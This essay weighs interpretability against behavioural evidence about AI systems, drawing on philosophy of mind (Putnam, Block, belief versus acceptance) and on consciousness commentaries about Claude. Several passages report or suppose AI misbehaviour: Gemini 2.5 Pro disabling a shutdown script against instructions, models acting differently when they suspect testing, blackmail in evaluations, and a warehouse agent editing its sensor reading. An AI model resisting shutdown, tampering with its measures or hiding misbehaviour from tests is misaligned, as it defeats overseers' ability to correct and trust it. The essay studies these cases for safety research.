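Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for interpretability in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. He argued that behaviour is poor evidence about deception, because a deceptive system will try to seem honest. Relying on it is a bit like trying to find terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. Amodei wanted the equivalent of a medical scan that would reveal tendencies to deceive or seek power before anyone saw their effects, and he expected it to exist within five to ten years. He worried that very powerful AI might arrive first, perhaps in 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's goal was that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems".

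Evaluation awareness has since made Amodei's argument about behaviour look stronger, but it does not show that internal tools are more reliable. The auditing results suggest that in early 2026 these tools were still far from the 2027 goal.

A month after Amodei's essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) replied in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that the whole approach was a mistake. They thought that tracing neurons and circuits was as unlikely to explain a large AI model as tracing molecules was to predict the weather. Such a model's weights can fill terabytes, and it would hardly need to be so big if a paragraph could explain what they do. They argued that any explanation short enough to understand will therefore leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They also listed methods that had caused excitement and then disappointed, such as saliency maps,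 which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision. A 2020 study found that one kind of saliency map barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the network with random numbers.

Their argument about size is a convincing reason to doubt that researchers can explain everything a large model does, but a less convincing reason to doubt that they can explain one behaviour, since Huang and colleagues got better predictions from a small part of the mechanism. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* also disputes the claim that the field has achieved almost nothing, giving examples of discoveries about networks' internals that led to better designs.

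Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to work on the inside of a model from the top down, by finding patterns across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty and then strengthening or suppressing them. This approach did not do much better in the head-to-head tests. Wu and colleagues included a method from the original work on it, and prompting also outperformed that method.

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's team announced that it had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. Its researchers had been disappointed by the progress of such work, including their own. The team now advises researchers to choose a task that has a measurable result and is relevant to the safety of future systems, and to start with the simplest methods. It recommends developing more complicated ones only when prompting, probing, steering and reading the model's written reasoning have all failed.

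In the team's own example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down before it had finished a set of mathematics problems, even when its instructions asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown, and that it sometimes gave priority to the problems. When they added to the instructions that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied. They ended their investigation there, without examining the model's activations.

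*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, defends trying to fully understand how AI systems work. Its main argument is that these systems will probably change a great deal, and somebody who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of noticing when it is about to stop working. By contrast, a programmer who fixes software by changing settings until it works doesn't know when it will break again.

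The essay also reports progress. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain how GPT-2 chooses between two names. The author's team has since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, it did so by training new, small models with few connections, and nobody has yet shown that this works for an existing large model. According to the essay, every current method scores zero on the strictest tests of an explanation.

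One reply to the essay argues that researchers may be unable to answer even a single question completely, because they would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network makes the answer wrong. On the other side of the debate, a reply to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their discoveries would be good for.

The head-to-head results support Google DeepMind's advice for anyone with a problem to solve today. They provide much less evidence about the ambitious programme, whose benefits are supposed to come later and with systems that don't exist yet. That makes the programme hard to refute, and it is also a good reason not to put off all other safety research until the programme produces results.

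### Is pragmatic interpretability behavioural engineering?

Researchers in the pragmatic programme judge knowledge of a model's internals largely by its effect on behaviour. Google DeepMind's team regards a feature that appears to represent evaluation awareness as weak evidence. It gives more weight to evidence that steering with a pattern taken from prompts about testing makes a model more likely to commit blackmail. The team would also judge ambitious reverse-engineering by what it makes possible. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that this standard crowds out understanding, because projects survive if they beat a behavioural baseline, whether or not anyone learned how the model works.

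Watson and Skinner would have recognised the standard. Skinner conceded that being able to set inner states directly would increase control, and steering makes this possible. Much pragmatic interpretability therefore shares the aims of behavioural engineering but has access to more variables. It also shares the methods of behavioural engineering when the simplest option turns out to be a prompt.

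Explaining a behaviour and controlling it are not always the same aim. The shutdown study used only behavioural methods, but the researchers wanted to know why the model resisted shutdown. Stopping the resistance would not have told them whether it came from confusion or a drive to survive.

The behavioural standard also fails in the case the team uses to introduce its programme, the subtraction of evaluation awareness from Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's researchers could not just subtract the pattern that produced the most misbehaviour, because doing so might have made the model malicious. They also could not rely on whether the model stopped mentioning tests. Subtracting several of the patterns had that effect without making blackmail more common, perhaps because the model still suspected a test. The researchers needed to know that they had removed the suspicion and little else, which is a claim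 about what was happening inside the model.

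## Can behaviour or mechanism show that a system has beliefs, goals or experiences?

Researchers who say that a model suspects it is being tested, or wants to finish a task, are describing it in words that people normally use about each other. Philosophers disagree about what these words refer to, and therefore about what evidence would justify applying them to a machine.

On a dispositional view, to believe something is to be disposed to act and respond in certain ways. A man who believes it is raining tends to take an umbrella, to answer "yes" if asked whether it is raining, and to look surprised if he finds the pavement dry. The view identifies the belief with these tendencies, so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the belief can't be a separate thing that causes him to pick up the umbrella.

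On a representational view, the man's belief is an inner state with the content that it is raining and the right causal role. Rain on the window or a weather forecast can produce this state, and together with his wish to stay dry it makes him reach for the umbrella. If this is what belief is, his behaviour is only evidence of it, and that evidence could mislead in either direction. A mental state might never show in behaviour, or convincing behaviour might have no mind behind it, and there is a famous thought experiment about each possibility.

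### Pain that never shows

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued against analytical behaviourism, which treats pain, like belief, as a disposition to behave in certain ways. In *Brains and Behavior* (1965), he imagined a community of "super-spartans" who have trained themselves never to wince, scream or sweat when they are in pain. They admit to being in agony, but only in a pleasant, even voice. After millions of years, their children are born with the same self-control. Their descendants, the "super-super-spartans", stop admitting to pain at all and pretend not to know the word. A super-super-spartan in pain may think that he will scream if it lasts another minute, but he never does.

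If this story makes sense, then "he is in pain" doesn't by itself imply anything about behaviour, even about what he would normally do. Putnam compared pain to a disease. Doctors used the word "polio" before anyone had found the virus, and they later decided that some patients with all the symptoms had never had polio. The word had always meant whatever normally causes those symptoms. Putnam thought that pain is likewise whatever normally causes wincing and screaming, so it can occur without them.

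Putnam argued that evidence from the brain could show whether the super-super-spartans feel pain, even though their behaviour could not. This answers a behaviourist who might call the story meaningless because nobody could test it. Putnam imagined scientists discovering waves from human brains and finding a simple way to decode them into English sentences that match what people say they were thinking. If the same code turned the super-super-spartans' waves into coherent complaints about pain, chance would not be a believable explanation. Astronomers reason the same way when they identify cadmium in the sun from lines in its light, although they have only heated cadmium on Earth. He accepted that later evidence could overturn the decoding, for example if a second kind of wave decoded into sentences saying that the first was a hoax.

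A better reply is that a disposition can exist without showing. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, and a super-spartan who lost his faith in self-control might start to scream. Putnam considered such a convert, who begins to wince and reports that his pains are no worse than before. He thought it absurd that whether the whole community feels pain should depend on whether one convert exists. A dispositionalist can answer that the convert only reveals a tendency the others already had. But that tendency depends on their beliefs and wishes, so the definition of pain still needs other mental terms, as in the example of the dental appointment. Putnam's story is less of a problem for Skinner, who accepted that private events such as pains exist.

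### A conversation from a stored table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block tried to show that a system can behave exactly as an intelligent one would without being intelligent. He argued against the view that intelligence, at least in conversation, is the capacity to give sensible replies to any series of remarks. This is a stronger version of the test proposed by the mathematician Alan Turing, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Because the definition refers to a capacity, people who are paralysed or who choose to act stupid still count as intelligent. The capacity also seems hard to fake, since anything that could pretend perfectly to be intelligent would apparently have to be intelligent.

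Block's machine imitates intelligent conversation by looking up its replies in a list. Its programmers write down every conversation that two parties could type in an hour in which one party's remarks are all sensible, perhaps basing those remarks on what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence. When the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. It can respond sensibly to anything, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". Any wit in its replies belongs to the programmers. He compared it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

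Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. He allowed that Martians whose minds worked very differently from ours could be fully intelligent. His argument excludes only some ways of producing the behaviour, such as looking up every reply.

The obvious objection is that the list would be too long to store. Block assumed that there are about 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 sentences, which gives (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, possible conversations. A machine could use a smaller list, with one reply to each possible series of remarks by the judge. By the judge's sixth sentence, that list would still need 10^90 entries, more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

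Block replied that this doesn't matter. He was refuting a definition, and a definition fails if a counterexample is logically possible, even if nobody could build it. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber accepts that, but argues in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007) that passing the test can still be overwhelming evidence that a machine isn't like Block's, given only weak assumptions about what can physically exist. He later calculated how much information space and time can hold and transmit, and found that a machine that had memorised all its answers could pass a test of a few seconds at most (summarised in his 2015 blog post, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence*).

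Block and Shieber are both right, because they answer different questions. Block shows that "intelligent" doesn't mean "able to converse sensibly", and Shieber shows that a tester in the real world can rule out Block's machine without opening it. But a behaviourist can't simply add the size limit to the definition. Block considered a definition that requires the system to converse sensibly without its search growing exponentially, and pointed out that this is already a condition on what happens inside the system.

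*On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) questions whether even the complete table would be mindless. It excludes the case in which thinking beings acted out all the replies in advance, because those beings would be supplying the intelligence. If a program that models a human mind generated the table instead, and one would credit that program with thoughts, it is less obvious that one should deny them to the table, which is only a faster version of the same program.

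A language model can recite some passages from its training text, but it can't be Block's machine, because even a trillion weights couldn't come close to storing the table. It must compute most of its replies by some more general method. Here behaviour and a little physics together show something about the mechanism, though not how good the method is. Block also suggested a smaller machine that would combine some stored conversations with tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 chatbot, which looked for keywords, so "My father is afraid of everybody" might produce "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" He thought this hybrid might do as well in the test as most people, and Shieber's calculation about pure memorisation doesn't rule it out.

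### Belief or mere acceptance?

*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) examines attempts to find beliefs inside language models. Researchers usually choose a candidate representation and check it against a list of features that beliefs should have. On one such list, the representations should mostly be true, be consistent with each other, work in the same way across different subjects, and influence what the model does.

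To look for beliefs in a language model, researchers train a probe on the activations produced by sentences labelled true or false, such as "China is bigger than the Vatican". If the probe labels new sentences correctly, the model seems to represent truth. An early probe failed when other researchers tried it on sentences containing "not". Later work found activation patterns that distinguish true from false negated sentences more reliably. But a probe might still be detecting something other than truth, such as whether experts generally believe a statement, because nearly every sentence in the training set would get the same label either way.

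Friedman and Duede's main worry is that even a successful probe may not distinguish belief from acceptance. They borrow the philosopher Michael Bratman's sense of acceptance, which is treating something as settled for the purpose of acting, whether or not one believes it. For example, a defence lawyer may treat her client's innocence as settled in court while privately doubting it. An acceptance can influence many outputs, apply to many subjects and fit together with other acceptances, so it could pass much the same tests as a belief.

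They suggest telling the two apart by changing the circumstances. Beliefs should respond to evidence and stay the same from one context to another, while acceptances depend on what is at stake. Suppose a user asks a model to plan a delivery and tells it to assume that a certain bridge is safe:

| Change | If the model believes the bridge is safe | If it only accepts this for the plan |
|---|---|---|
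| An engineer reports cracks | It becomes less confident | It may keep the assumption |
| Someone asks about the bridge in another conversation, with the same evidence | It still says the bridge is safe | It may say something else |
| The lorry is carrying schoolchildren instead of gravel | Its confidence stays the same | It may drop the assumption |

The last of these tests needs care, because people also act more cautiously on their beliefs when more is at stake. Suppose a model is 95% confident that the bridge will hold, a successful crossing earns 1 point, and a collapse loses 10. Sending the lorry earns an average of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 points, so the model should send it. If a collapse loses 100 points, the average is −4.05 and the model should not send the lorry, even though it is still 95% confident that the bridge will hold.

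A tester can get round this by varying the stakes and checking whether one level of confidence explains all the choices. A model that is 95% confident should stop sending the lorry when a collapse would lose it more than 19 points. If it sends the lorry with 500 points at stake while planning, but advises against crossing with 5 at stake when someone asks for its own opinion, no single level of confidence explains both choices, because the first requires at least 99.8% and the second no more than 83%. This would be good but not conclusive evidence of acceptance. Some philosophers think that a person's beliefs are fragmented, so that different situations bring out different ones, and a fragmented believer could make the same choices. Giving the model new evidence during the planning task would help to distinguish these explanations.

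These tests are all behavioural, but researchers could also read a probe while varying the stakes and the evidence. If the reading changes with the evidence but not with the stakes, the probe is tracking something more like belief. Friedman and Duede's objection is therefore strongest against probes trained and tested on isolated sentences. They want to combine internal tools with behavioural tests, but they think behaviour in varied settings should come first. They call their approach "ecologically sensitive" and treat a language model's environment as a conversation that a tester can change through the prompt, the available tools, the earlier messages or the model's training.

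Representationalists can respond to the complaint that behavioural evidence about language models is thin by pointing to the models' internals. Friedman and Duede quote Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein, who concede that there is much less behavioural evidence than there is for humans, but add that "we have perfect internal access to LLMs". This access helps in cases like Putnam's. If training has taught a model never to reveal something it represents, researchers may still be able to detect it in the model's activations, just as brain waves revealed the super-super-spartans' hidden pain.

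Researchers still have to interpret the activations by relating them to texts, situations or the model's outputs, and their choice of labels affects what they find. For example, researchers studied a model trained on moves in the board game Othello to see whether it kept track of the board. Their results differed greatly depending on whether they labelled the squares as black and white or as belonging to the current player and the opponent. Access to a model's internals makes up for missing behavioural evidence only when researchers already know how to interpret those internals, and that knowledge comes partly from behaviour.

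### Two definitions of a misaligned goal

People who worry about misaligned AI use the word "goal" in two senses. On a behavioural definition, a model has a misaligned goal if it competently does things its developers didn't want. On a mechanistic definition, it has a misaligned goal if it contains a representation of some outcome they didn't want and chooses its actions because they lead to that outcome.

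Suppose a company trains an agent to keep a warehouse stocked, and the stock sensor is always accurate during training. Later the sensor sticks at "low", and the agent skilfully finds suppliers and orders boxes until they block the corridors. The order records are enough to show that the agent is misaligned on the behavioural definition, even if nobody knows why it placed the orders. Concluding that an agent is aligned in this sense takes far more evidence, because its behaviour has to be acceptable in every situation it will meet, including rare ones.

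The orders don't show whether the agent has a misaligned goal in the mechanistic sense. It may only have a habit of ordering boxes whenever the sensor's reading is low, or it may be ordering them to get a high reading. A tester could distinguish these possibilities by giving the agent another way to raise the reading, such as permission to edit it. An agent with only the habit will keep ordering boxes, while one that aims for a high reading may edit the number and stop ordering. Pursuing the same outcome by new means, when the old ones are blocked or a better one appears, is good behavioural evidence of a goal.

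A mechanist would look for the goal inside the agent. After finding a pattern that represents a high reading, the researcher would have to change the represented target, say to a medium reading, and check that the agent's plans change to match, because an agent could represent an outcome without aiming for it. The change should carry over to several different ways of reaching the target. If it only makes the agent order fewer boxes, the researcher may have found part of the ordering habit.

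A model with a harmful goal and no opportunity to act on it is the AI version of a super-spartan. It is misaligned under the mechanistic definition, but its behaviour so far gives no sign of this. An agent with a bad habit and no goal behind it is misaligned only under the behavioural definition. The behavioural definition is enough for deciding whether to withdraw the warehouse agent. The mechanistic one matters more for predicting what an agent would do with powers it has never had, because a plan to control the reading is much more likely to lead to new behaviour than a habit of ordering boxes.

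The mechanistic definition may also fail to fit, because a network's planning need not be organised around a distinct stored goal. Friedman and Duede discuss work by the philosopher Iwan Williams on whether models have intentions. An intention normally involves some commitment to a plan. When a model writing a couplet had settled on "hat" as the final word, the alternative "cat" could still influence the line, which Williams took as evidence against full commitment. Friedman and Duede reply that people often keep a second plan open while carrying out the first. So researchers can agree on what happens inside the network and still disagree about whether to call it an intention.

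### Talk about experience

An agent could meet either definition of a misaligned goal without feeling anything. Many philosophers think that an experience such as pain has a felt quality, which is neither behaviour nor a disposition to behave. What people say is still useful evidence of what they feel. When a person complains of toothache, the listener knows that the two of them have similar bodies, and that people usually learn the word partly by having toothaches.

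A language model learns to talk about toothache from text written by people who have had it. Training rewards the model for producing words like theirs, so it would probably describe pain convincingly whether or not it felt any. Suppose a model would say it has feelings with probability 0.95 if it had them and 0.90 if it didn't. Hearing it say so multiplies the odds that it has feelings by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, which would raise an initial estimate of 10% to 10.5%. A denial is weak evidence too, especially if the developers trained the model to give one.

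People also infer a great deal about a system from how it talks. Weizenbaum's program had only about 200 lines of code, but Block recalls that Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. A system's descriptions of its own experience would be much better evidence if it had never been exposed to human discussion of experience. Current language models don't meet this condition because they learn from so much human writing.

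### Is the workspace conscious?

Looking inside a model avoids the problem of imitated talk, but it requires a theory of which mechanisms matter. Anthropic's researchers compared the patterns they found with the Jacobian lens to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists think underlies consciousness. They invited comments from several outside experts, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuroscientific theory. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, disagree about how much the findings prove.

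Dehaene and Naccache are the most enthusiastic. Their theory holds that we are conscious of something when information about it enters the workspace and becomes available throughout the brain, and that there is nothing more to explain. They find that Claude "clearly exhibits many of the ingredients". The patterns are reportable, limited in number, widely used by the rest of the network, and more important for flexible reasoning than for routine tasks.

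Anthropic tried some of the tests suggested from research on human consciousness. In one, Claude read a passage that implied France without naming it, then was asked to name either France or a different country. When the researchers removed the "France" pattern from the earlier of the layers they tested, Claude could still name France, but it failed about five times as often when asked for a different country. Holding back an obvious answer is the kind of control that the theory associates with consciousness.

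Dehaene and Naccache also list important differences between Claude and the human brain. In the brain, information enters the workspace through a sudden burst of self-sustaining activity, and the evidence for anything similar in Claude is incomplete. Claude has little of the brain's continuous looping activity, no body to produce pleasure or pain, and no lasting memory of its conversations. Dehaene and Naccache doubt it has any sense of being the same self over time.

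Patrick Butlin and three co-authors, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, are more cautious in the same set of commentaries. They accept that some of Claude's representations are specially available for reasoning and report, but they aren't sure that these form one unified workspace. They also distinguish this availability, called access consciousness, from phenomenal consciousness, which is how experience feels. Researchers developed the workspace theory largely by comparing conscious and unconscious processing in people, so it may leave out conditions that every person meets and Claude does not, such as having a body or being made of living cells. Butlin and his co-authors regard the findings as the most significant evidence of consciousness that mechanistic interpretability has produced, but remain highly uncertain whether Claude has any experiences.

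In a third commentary, Nanda reproduced the paper's main findings on an open model. He accepts that models keep intermediate results in something like a working memory, but he says the paper hardly changed his view on whether they are conscious.
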